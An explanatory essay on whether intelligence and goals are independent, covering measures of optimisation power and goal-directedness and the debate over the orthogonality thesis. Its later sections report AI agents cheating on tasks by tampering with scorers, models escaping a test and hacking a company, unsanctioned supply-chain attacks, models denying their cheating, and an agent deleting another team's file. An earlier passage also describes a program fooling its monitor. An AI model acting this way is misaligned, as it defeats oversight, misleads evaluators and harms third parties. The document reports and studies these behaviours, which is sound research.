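Suppose an agent chooses left or right twice, and its goal is to go left as often as possible. If it chose at random, the four possible sequences would be equally likely. Its score is log₂(4/n), where n is the number of sequences at least as good as the one it chose. Left-left scores log₂(4/1) = 2 bits, because no other sequence is as good. Right-left scores log₂(4/3), or about 0.42 bits, because three of the four sequences contain at least one left turn. Right-right scores 0, because all four sequences are at least as good.

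| Sequence | Goal: go left as often as possible | Goal: do exactly right-left |
|---|---|---|
| Left-left | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Left-right | 0.42 bits | 0 bits |
| Right-left | 0.42 bits | 2 bits |
| Right-right | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The agent that only wants to go left now gets the highest possible score, and an agent that is content with anything scores 0, because every outcome is as good as the one it got. But as the last column shows, right-left is a poor result for an agent that wants to go left and a perfect one for an agent whose goal is exactly right-left. Every sequence has a goal that only it satisfies, so if testers can choose any goal after seeing the behaviour, every agent can get 2 bits, including one that tossed a coin. The score can separate capable agents from incapable ones only if some limit is set on which goals count.

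Even with the right goal, the score depends partly on how demanding that goal is. An agent that wants to go left at least once can never score more than 0.42 bits, since three of the four possible sequences satisfy its goal. A highly capable agent with an easy goal may therefore score below a mediocre agent with a harder one. If intelligence meant optimisation power, the orthogonality thesis would fail for easy goals, because no agent with such a goal could score highly.

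Counting outcomes also requires deciding which are possible and how likely each would be without the agent. If we treat lying still as a stone's goal, the stone scores high when every position is equally likely, but 0 when compared with what stones normally do. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a review of such measures, handles this by replacing M/N with the probability of doing at least as well under some default distribution. A commenter on the review objects that choosing the default is most of the problem. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and the measure can reflect that difference only if the default distribution already accounts for it.

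The same commenter imagines two buttons, one that produces the best possible world for the agent and one that produces a taco. Both are equally easy to press, yet pressing the first counts as vastly more optimisation power. Optimisation power measures how unusual a result is, and an unusual result can come from the agent's skill or from a helpful environment.

A ranking also leaves out how much better one outcome is than another. The review tries to correct this by calculating the share of the default expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the actual one, with utility measured upwards from the worst outcome. Suppose three equally likely outcomes have utilities of 0, 1 and 2. The best outcome provides two-thirds of the total, which gives a score of 0.58 bits. Adding an outcome with a utility of −1,000 and zero probability reduces the best outcome's share to about a third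 and raises the score to 1.58 bits. An event that can't occur should not affect an agent's capability score, and the review concludes that the search for a satisfactory measure continues.

### Penalising complicated goals

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, compares an agent's policy with random policies instead of comparing outcomes. *PreDCA*, a summary of one of Kosoy's talks, gives the measure for an agent with policy π and utility function U as

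g(π | U) = −log₂ Pr[U(π′) ≥ U(π)]

where π′ is a random policy and U(π) is the utility to expect from following π. This removes some of the effect of luck. Someone who wins a lottery at odds of one in sixteen million has about 24 bits of optimisation power, but buying a ticket was no better a policy for the winner than for the losers, so all of them have the same g.

Tailor-made goals would still give every agent a high score, so Kosoy penalises complicated goals. The probability that an agent has utility function U is proportional to 2^(g(π | U) − K(U)), where K(U) is the Kolmogorov complexity of U. A goal's probability doubles with each additional bit of achievement and halves with each additional bit of complexity. *PreDCA* explains that without this penalty a table would count as an excellent agent, because it does very well at the goal of being exactly that table.

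In the two-choice example, the penalty works only roughly, because the goals are too short for their complexity to mean much. It works better with 100 choices. An agent that always goes left achieves the goal of going left as often as possible. Random coin tosses would match it with probability 2^(−100), so this counts as 100 bits of achievement. If a program for that goal takes 10 bits, subtracting them leaves 90. An agent that behaves like a series of coin tosses also gets 100 bits of achievement for the goal of producing exactly its sequence, but describing that sequence usually takes about 100 bits, which leaves about zero.

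A jammed switch that always sends the machine left would still get 90 bits, because the comparison is with coin tosses, which almost never produce a hundred left turns. If the random policies come instead from random short programs, "always go left" is common. Suppose its program also takes 10 bits, so it turns up about once in a thousand draws. The switch then gets about 10 bits for achievement and loses 10 for the complexity of its goal, which leaves a score of about zero.

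Kosoy's overview of this research, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), develops the idea into a measure of how much a policy resembles that of an agent at all. In a simplified version, where the agent's prior beliefs are known, the measure is

g(π) = max_U [ min K(π′) − K(U) ]

where the minimum is over all policies π′ that do at least as well as π by the standard of U. A policy scores highly if some simple goal explains it and only complicated policies could achieve that goal as well. The rules of chess and the aim of winning take little space to write down, whereas the knowledge in a strong player's head takes a great deal. AIXI has an infinite score, because no program can match it. In the full version, which also searches for the beliefs that best explain the policy, changing the reference machine changes the score by no more than a fixed amount, a guarantee that Υ lacks.

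Kosoy offers this measure as a reply to Armstrong and Mindermann, and it excludes their three strange explanations. The goal of doing exactly what the policy does is about as complicated as the policy, so its score is near zero. If the agent wants nothing, every policy does equally well, and the score is again near zero. If the sign of a skilled agent's real goal is reversed, the agent does very badly at the reversed goal and almost any policy does at least as well, so the score is also low. But the measure excludes these explanations by assuming that agents are good at achieving goals that are simpler than their behaviour. That is a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann say is necessary. It is plausible, but it comes from the measure's designer rather than from the behaviour.

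The assumption also helps less with people than with ideal agents. Kosoy expects that an observer could infer a goal almost exactly only as the agent's score approaches infinity. Even in that limit, the theory is incomplete. Kosoy conjectured that if AIXI has the same policy for two utility functions, those functions must agree near every history, apart from a change of scale, but has since marked the conjecture as false in that form, though other versions might be true.

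Another problem is that capable policies can have short programs. A program that plays perfect chess by exhaustive search would fit on a page, and K doesn't include running time, so the measure would give this program a low score. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes the current definition as tentative and expects to replace K with a measure that accounts for realistic limits on computing.

Kosoy also argues that people's irrationality is no reason to doubt that they have goals. When people learn that they have been behaving irrationally, they tend to change their behaviour, which suggests that it was a mistake and not a preference. Whether people change their behaviour in this way could therefore serve as a test for telling mistakes from preferences. However, Armstrong and Mindermann cite experiments in which people sometimes reversed their view of what was rational after hearing a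 case for a different answer, so the result of the test could depend on which arguments people heard.

### Goal-directedness as predictability

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. The paper measures how much better an observer can predict an agent's actions by assuming that the agent pursues a given utility function than by guessing at random.

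They use a mouse that starts in the middle of a corridor. Cheese lies to the left or the right with equal probability, and the mouse sees where it is before moving. An observer who thinks that the mouse wants cheese predicts action d in situation s with probability

π_β(d | s) = exp(β E[U | d, s]) / Σ_d′ exp(β E[U | d′, s])

Here E[U | d, s] is the utility to expect from the action, and β represents how reliably the mouse chooses well. If β is 0, the prediction is a coin toss. As β grows, the observer becomes more confident that the mouse will go to the cheese. For a single decision with n possible actions, the *maximum entropy goal-directedness* of policy π is

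MEG_U(π) = max_β E_π[log π_β(d | s) − log(1/n)]

The formula lets the observer choose the most accurate β, so an agent can be goal-directed without being perfect. Suppose that cheese is worth 1 and no cheese −1, and that the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction also gives it an 80% chance of doing so, and the score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the most possible with two actions. (These figures use natural logarithms, and 0.69 is the same as one bit.)

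Three simple mice show how this differs from Kosoy's g. The mouse has four fixed policies: go to the cheese, avoid it, always go left or always go right. If they are equally likely as random policies, the scores for the goal of getting cheese are:

| Mouse | g | MEG |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 2 bits | 0.69 |
| Always goes left | 0.42 bits | 0 |
| Always avoids the cheese | 0 bits | 0.69 |

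MEG gives no credit to the mouse that always goes left, because knowing where the cheese is does not help predict where the mouse will go. It gives full credit to the mouse that avoids cheese, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues note that consistently missing the cheese is as unlikely to be an accident as consistently finding it. They add that one could instead give such a mouse a negative score. With either score, the measure detects that cheese matters to the mouse's behaviour, but someone still has to decide whether the mouse dislikes cheese or wants it and consistently fails to get it.

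MEG also depends on which goals the tester considers. When the goal is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues take the highest score over a chosen class of utility functions. If that class includes the goal of always going left, the mouse with that habit also scores 0.69. If the class contained every possible goal, every mouse with a fixed policy would get the maximum score, just as every sequence could get 2 bits of optimisation power. The measure gives no credit for goals whose outcome the agent can't affect, such as making the sun rise.

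An agent can have a high MEG without being highly capable, since finding cheese in plain sight is easy. A capable agent may also make little effort. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a 2025 measure by Tom Everitt and others that takes into account a language model's abilities relevant to a task. They found that goal-directedness on this measure differed from performance and was fairly consistent across tasks. This is some evidence that testers can separate effort from ability, but only when they have set the goal.

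### Measuring capability without knowing the goal

Another approach is to measure intelligence without specifying the agent's final goal. *Measuring intelligence and reverse engineering goals*, an essay on the alignment forum LessWrong, points out that it would be silly to call a paperclip maximiser stupid for making few staples. The essay proposes measuring an agent's intelligence by how well it tends to achieve convergent instrumental goals, such as collecting energy, which would help to make either product.

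Under this measure, the agent that ignores reward would get credit for its planning, and the tester would not have to guess what it wanted. But some goals would bring higher scores than others. An agent that wanted to die as soon as possible would acquire nothing, and an impatient agent would spend its resources before they could grow. The essay accepts this and suggests that a measure truly independent of goals may be hard to find. A commenter adds that many tasks, such as answering one question, leave no room for instrumental goals. In such a task, the measure could not distinguish an ignorant agent from one that knew the answer and chose to give a wrong one.

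### What access to the inside would add

The planner-reward theorem limits what an observer can infer from behaviour, but the agent may still have a separate capability and goal. Similarly, a rectangle has a length and a width even though its area doesn't determine them. AIXI with a utility function is defined with a goal separate from its predictions, even though its policy alone would fit any reward function.

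Three programs that always go left can work in different ways. The first contains a search procedure and a stored goal of going left, and it takes the best action it finds. The second contains a stored goal of going right, but takes the worst action for that goal. The third consists of the single instruction "go left". No test of their behaviour could tell them apart, but an engineer with access to the code could change the stored goal in the first two. Changing "left" to "right" makes the first program go right, and changing "right" to "left" makes the second go right too. The third has no stored goal.

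Looking inside an agent can therefore distinguish a planner from a reflex. It is less decisive about whether the agent is maximising one reward or minimising its opposite, because minimising right turns and maximising left turns amount to the same thing here. Access to the agent's predictions helps. The losing parent wanted to lose if they expected each blunder to lead to defeat and made it for that reason, whereas the blunders were mistakes if the parent expected them to win. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer knows everything the parent would do but not what the parent expects.

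*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* notes that behavioural experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal, but only if the agent chooses optimally and carries its goal over perfectly to new environments, and the experimenter can observe everything and design the environments. These strong assumptions probably fail for language models, so the paper supplements behavioural tests by examining the models' internal states for information related to the goal, without assuming a particular reward function.

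*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) is sceptical of both methods and concludes that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. Finding information about a goal inside a system does not settle whether the system wants it, since a chess program that models its opponent also represents the opponent's aim of winning. A better test is to change the supposed goal and see whether the system uses the same knowledge and planning to pursue the new one. The observer chooses what to change, but the result does not depend on the observer.

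The theorem leaves open whether a given agent has a goal that someone could change without damaging its abilities, and the three programs also show why the answer may differ between systems. In the program with the search procedure, changing one word changes the goal and leaves the abilities intact. If a system stored its skills and preferences in the same places, any change to one might alter the other, and then no planner and reward function would correspond to separate parts of the system.

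## Whether evolved and trained minds keep capability and values apart

A programmer can write an agent's planning procedure and its goal separately, then change one without changing the other. Evolution and machine learning instead shape a whole system by keeping whatever succeeds, so its skills and preferences may come to depend on each other. The argument from AIXI can't settle whether they do, because it concerns ideal agents that neither evolved nor were trained.

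### Building machines with chosen goals

Armstrong argues that if people can build human-level machines, they can give those machines almost any goal. The easiest case is a machine with a utility function written into its program, because its engineers could replace the function and keep everything else. But many possible designs, including neural networks, have no such function, and neither do people, so Armstrong needs other arguments for those cases.

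Armstrong argues from the variety of human motives, using examples such as saints, serial killers, firefighters and conceptual artists. If even one person has ever had a goal, he reasons, a machine could have it too, most obviously in the case of a digital copy of that person's brain. Designers could then push the goal further, for instance by rewarding the copy of a saint for ever more saintly behaviour. More speculatively, they might take a charity worker obsessed with saving lives in distant countries and replace "saving lives" with "maximising the number of paperclips".

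The variety of human goals is good evidence that one kind of brain can support many different goals, but it is weaker evidence about goals no human has had. Saints and serial killers nearly all dislike pain and hunger, and many of their other wants are ordinary. The charity worker's brain might also use the same connections to care about strangers and to understand them, in which case the operation would damage both.

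Armstrong next proposes combining two algorithms. Threatening people with a gun can make them do almost anything without changing their abilities, so he suggests putting the gunman and the victim into one program. The gunman is a simple monitor that measures progress towards a goal, such as the number of paperclips, and punishes or erases the rest of the program if it falls short. The victim needs only human-level intelligence and a strong wish to survive. But the victim then has a reason to fool the monitor, like the machine that tapes a photograph over the camera. Armstrong expects a humanlike victim to adopt the imposed goal soon, as some hostages come to sympathise with their captors. A machine without human social instincts might never do so.

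To cover machines more capable than people, Armstrong imagines an *oracle*, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the world. A human-level machine whose goal was to make paperclips could ask the oracle what each possible action would lead to, then take the one that yields the most paperclips. Together they would form a superintelligent agent with that goal. Armstrong says that anyone who denies this must hold that a general skill at prediction works only for agents with certain goals.

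The difficulty is choosing the questions. If a plan has 20 steps with ten options at each, there are 10²⁰ possible plans, and asking about every one would take more than 3,000 years at a billion questions per second. The oracle would also have to suggest which plans are worth asking about, and that depends on the goal.

Armstrong also argues against the view that all advanced machines will settle on a few goals. A builder who wanted a machine to make paperclips and foresaw its goals changing would try to prevent the change, so the view requires every such builder to fail. And if builders do fail, their mistakes might just as easily produce machines with many different goals as machines that share the same few.

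### Values as a guide to what matters

The systems theorist Francis Heylighen thinks that intelligence and values meet in deciding what deserves attention. Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that knowledge and values evolved together because both served survival. A bat's echolocation distinguishes insects to chase, obstacles to avoid and open space, rather than giving the bat a neutral map. Heylighen borrows the term *vicarious selector* from the psychologist Donald Campbell for an internal mechanism that rejects a bad action before natural selection can. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry that might have poisoned it. What an organism learns therefore depends on what it needs, and Heylighen concludes that evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden".

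Heylighen also makes an argument from computation. A chess player with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns faces 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible versions. No physical computer could evaluate them all. Artificial intelligence researchers call the impossibility of checking everything that might be relevant the *frame problem*. According to Heylighen, organisms avoid this problem because their values filter out most possibilities before they start to reason.

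Language models predict plausible continuations of a text. Because people wrote the text they learned from, Heylighen argues, a plausible answer tends to be one that people would find correct and acceptable. If someone asked a model to design a system that maximises paperclip production, it would draw on learned information about materials and machinery. He puts the probability that it would suggest human flesh as a raw material at zero.

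Heylighen accepts that separating knowledge from values is convenient in mathematics, but denies that the separation holds in organisms or language models. He also makes the stronger claim that a machine devoted to a single utility function could not become powerful in the real world, because it would face the frame problem again. If true, this would refute Armstrong's thesis for physical agents as well as any claim about which goals are likely.

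The evolutionary argument explains how skills arose, but it doesn't show that their uses are limited. People use brains that evolved for survival and reproduction to prove theorems and to keep vows of celibacy. Armstrong's saints and serial killers also share an evolutionary history.

The frame problem shows that a capable agent needs some way to ignore most possibilities, but not that it needs human values to do so. Chess is one of Heylighen's examples, and computers beat the best human players using filters that serve only to win games. An AI that makes paperclips could learn to notice steel prices and power cuts in the same way. Heylighen replies that such shortcuts depend on the type of problem and do not transfer easily to others. He also lists obstacles that no planner could fully anticipate, from termites to software bugs, and notes that fixing one problem can worsen another, as when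 replacing wood with metal to stop termites increases the risk of rust. But human factory managers don't anticipate everything either, and a machine would only have to plan better than its rivals.

He also expects that forcing a language model to serve one goal would make it less creative, and therefore worse even at achieving that goal, because it would ignore ideas that did not contribute directly. This contradicts the strong form of the thesis in Arbital, according to which a goal adds no difficulty beyond that of achieving it. But a good planner would explore indirect ideas whenever it expected some of them to help.

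His account of language models also fits awkwardly with the *guardrails* he recommends, which are training and rules that make a model refuse harmful requests. If knowledge and values always came together, a model that knew how to make a weapon would need no extra training to refuse to explain it. The safety company Gray Swan tests how often attackers get past such refusals. In its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons has a 1.4% chance of succeeding with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance with Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. An attacker can thus use a model's knowledge for a purpose that its developers trained it to refuse, although that purpose is the attacker's, not the model's.

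Models that act on their own have also taken steps that ordinary norms forbid. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation, according to *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. Developers train such agents partly by rewarding success, which can favour steps that most people who wrote the training text would have condemned. Heylighen acknowledges this danger in general terms, but it weakens his claim that learned norms will keep a model's intermediate steps acceptable.

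### Which goals are likely

In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), Goertzel grants that the orthogonality thesis may be true but asks who cares about possibility "in principle". He proposes an Interdependency Thesis instead: in the actual world, different levels of intelligence go with very different probabilities of having each final goal. This can hold even if every combination of intelligence and goals is possible. It denies that the two are statistically independent, but Bostrom's thesis does not assert that they are.

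Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, argues that an outcome can be possible but too unlikely to worry about. His example is that thermodynamics allows a person's head to reassemble itself into a three-headed robotic chicken. He suggests that some kinds of intelligence may suit some kinds of goals, and that the minds people build will not be random draws from all possible minds, because people will design and teach them and later experience will shape them further. In *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems*, he develops this into a Value Learning Thesis: if people teach a machine human values through interaction while its intelligence grows towards the human level, it will probably come to hold those values genuinely.

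In the earlier exchange, Goertzel proposed a less convincing mechanism. He argued that calculating the digits of pi is too simple to need superintelligence, so a superintelligence with that goal would probably lose it through contact with the real world and end up with something "less idiotic". One commenter replied that pi leaves plenty for a powerful mind to do, since people already devote their lives to looking for patterns in its digits, proving theorems about it, inventing faster algorithms and building special supercomputers. Luke Muehlhauser, who then directed the Singularity Institute, an AI safety research group, asked why an intelligent system would judge its final goal stupid and change it, when keeping the goal would help to achieve it.

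Goertzel's better answer is that a system that will only build successors with its own utility function might lose a struggle for power, because it has fewer designs to choose from than a system that will build any successor. This would make fixed goals rarer among powerful machines, but it would not make those machines' goals kind.

A stronger point is that builders do not choose minds at random, so even if most possible minds do not care about people, it does not follow that the first superintelligence won't. This doesn't show that teaching a machine good values will work, and a careless training method could make bad goals common. Muehlhauser and Goertzel both appeal to intuition here, and Goertzel admits that he cannot fully justify his expectation that a well-raised machine would be benevolent.

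### Goals that change with understanding

In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Jessica Taylor, a writer on AI alignment, takes a position between independence and convergence, in which agents' goals tend to change as the agents become more intelligent but do not all become the same. Taylor mainly denies Arbital's strong form of the orthogonality thesis, and only doubts the weaker claim that the combinations of intelligence and goals are possible.

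Intelligence affects the structure of an agent's goals, because intelligent agents will tend to lose inconsistent preferences. For example, an agent with circular preferences among tea, coffee and water will pay a cent to swap water for coffee, another to swap the coffee for tea, and a third to swap the tea for water, which leaves it with the water it started with and three cents poorer. Perfect consistency takes more computation than a limited agent has. But even a consistent agent could want very different things, since a desire for paperclips can be as consistent as a desire for human welfare.

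Another mechanism makes some goals cheaper to hold. Taylor reads the strong form as saying that the length of an agent's program is roughly

K(agent) ≈ K(intelligence) + K(goal) + constant

A program that combines a planner with a goal is shorter if the goal uses concepts the planner already contains. Suppose that adding a goal about shapes to a planner that already contains geometric concepts takes 30 bits, and adding an unrelated goal takes 40. If each extra bit halves a program's probability, the goal about shapes is about a thousand times as likely. Yet the ten extra bits of memory needed for the unrelated goal would hardly affect the planner's performance. Favouring shorter programs could therefore make some goals far more common without making the others a practical handicap. Developers do not pick programs at random, but training might similarly favour goals that reuse what a network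 has already learned.

Taylor also argues that learning can change the concepts in which an agent's goal is expressed. A machine that wants paperclips might come to describe the world in terms of physics, with no obvious category for paperclips. It would then have to decide which arrangements of matter count as paperclips, and its old goal might not settle the question. Taylor knows of no satisfactory method for translating a goal from one set of concepts to another, and promises to drop this argument if someone finds one. People can do this roughly. They kept caring about their friends after learning that friends are made of atoms, and a factory can count paperclips without defining them in terms of particles. The problem is more serious for a machine that pushes its goal to extremes, because unusual borderline cases could then matter a great deal.

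Taylor's further example is *logical induction*, a model of limited reasoning that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements nobody has yet proved or refuted. It does this by running a betting market among a growing number of programs. Some statements can never be proved or refuted from the given axioms, so their probabilities could settle at many different values, but they still shift to fit the others as the market continues. If a symbol in this system stood for utility, its value would shift too. Taylor sees no clean way to divide such a system into beliefs that reasoning improves and values that it doesn't change. However, a designer could build an agent that keeps its utility function outside the market, so the example shows only that values can drift with reasoning.

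Taylor presents another argument as weaker than the one from consistency. Suppose one person thinks the chance of rain is 1/2, and another thinks it is 2/3 but values outcomes on rainy days half as much. They will make the same choices about umbrellas, because the higher probability exactly offsets the lower value. Taylor infers that if beliefs change with intelligence, values probably do too. But an agent could store its beliefs and values separately even if an observer cannot separate them by watching its behaviour.

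Taylor guesses that intelligence and values are only about three degrees away from full convergence, but admits that it is unclear what this number means. The researcher Wei Dai replies that the practical lesson hardly changes, because it matters which kind of superintelligence people build as long as superintelligences could end up with different values and only some of those match the values people should have.

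### Capability and conduct in the same systems

Goertzel's thesis is about what happens in practice, so tests of real systems can bear on it. Gray Swan measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a test with 25 scenarios in 11 environments, in which the company ran each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose and crossing a boundary. Gray Swan has tested 20 models, and its tracker and InternetUA give these results among others:

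| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The smallest gaps mean little, since each figure is an average over 25 scenarios and a change of 7.5 percentage points in one of them would account for the difference between the two OpenAI models. The large gaps are more likely to be meaningful. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which suggests that a developer's methods matter, but Google DeepMind's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%.

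To find out whether capability itself affects cheating, researchers would have to compare models from the same developer as well as across developers. Suppose one company's models score 80 and 90 on a capability test and cheat in 2% and 4% of runs, while another's score 50 and 60 and cheat in 40% and 50%. The first company's models are more capable and cheat much less than the second's, even though the more capable model within each company cheats more. The overall pattern would then reflect differences between the companies, not an effect of capability on cheating.

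How often a model cheats also depends partly on its ability. The US standards agency NIST warns that more capable models may get better at finding new ways to cheat. Suppose a weak model notices a way to cheat in 5% of runs and always takes it, while a strong model notices one in 90% of runs and takes it a tenth of the time. The weak model cheats in 5% of runs and the strong one in 9%, even though the strong one is much less likely to cheat when it notices a way to.

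Newer models do not always behave better. In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. These included supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it relies on. The institute had asked the models only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation, and another AI system simulated everything they interacted with. It also turned off the filters that normally block such activity, to see what GPT-6 Astra would attempt. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) describes the institute's earlier test of five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked.

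Results from tests of moral reasoning are more favourable. Heylighen cites studies in which language models seem to improve at moral reasoning as they improve at reasoning in general. Some recent chatbots appear to reach the highest stage of moral development described by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, at which people reason from universal principles. But a model can answer a moral dilemma very well without acting on its answer, just as a person who doesn't care about morality can write good papers on ethics.

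Some evidence also suggests that training can link skills to conduct. InternetUA reports an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. This supports the critics' view that training does not change one part of a system in isolation. It does not support the hope that the link favours good values, because the models behaved worse elsewhere after learning a way to succeed.

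Bostrom's claim concerns only what is possible, so even a perfect correlation between capability and good conduct would not refute it. The most capable models might all behave well because their developers trained them to. To test Arbital's strong form, researchers would have to train similar systems towards different goals with the same computing power and compare their abilities. A large and persistent disadvantage for some goals would count against the strong form.

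An agent's behaviour in a test also doesn't establish its final goal. In one of the Gray Swan scenarios that Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. The agent might have cared only about finishing the task, or it might not have realised that anyone needed the file. A tester could change the scenario so that deleting the file no longer freed any space. If the agent then left the file alone, it had probably deleted the file in the original scenario to make room, but the tester still wouldn't know why it wanted to make room.
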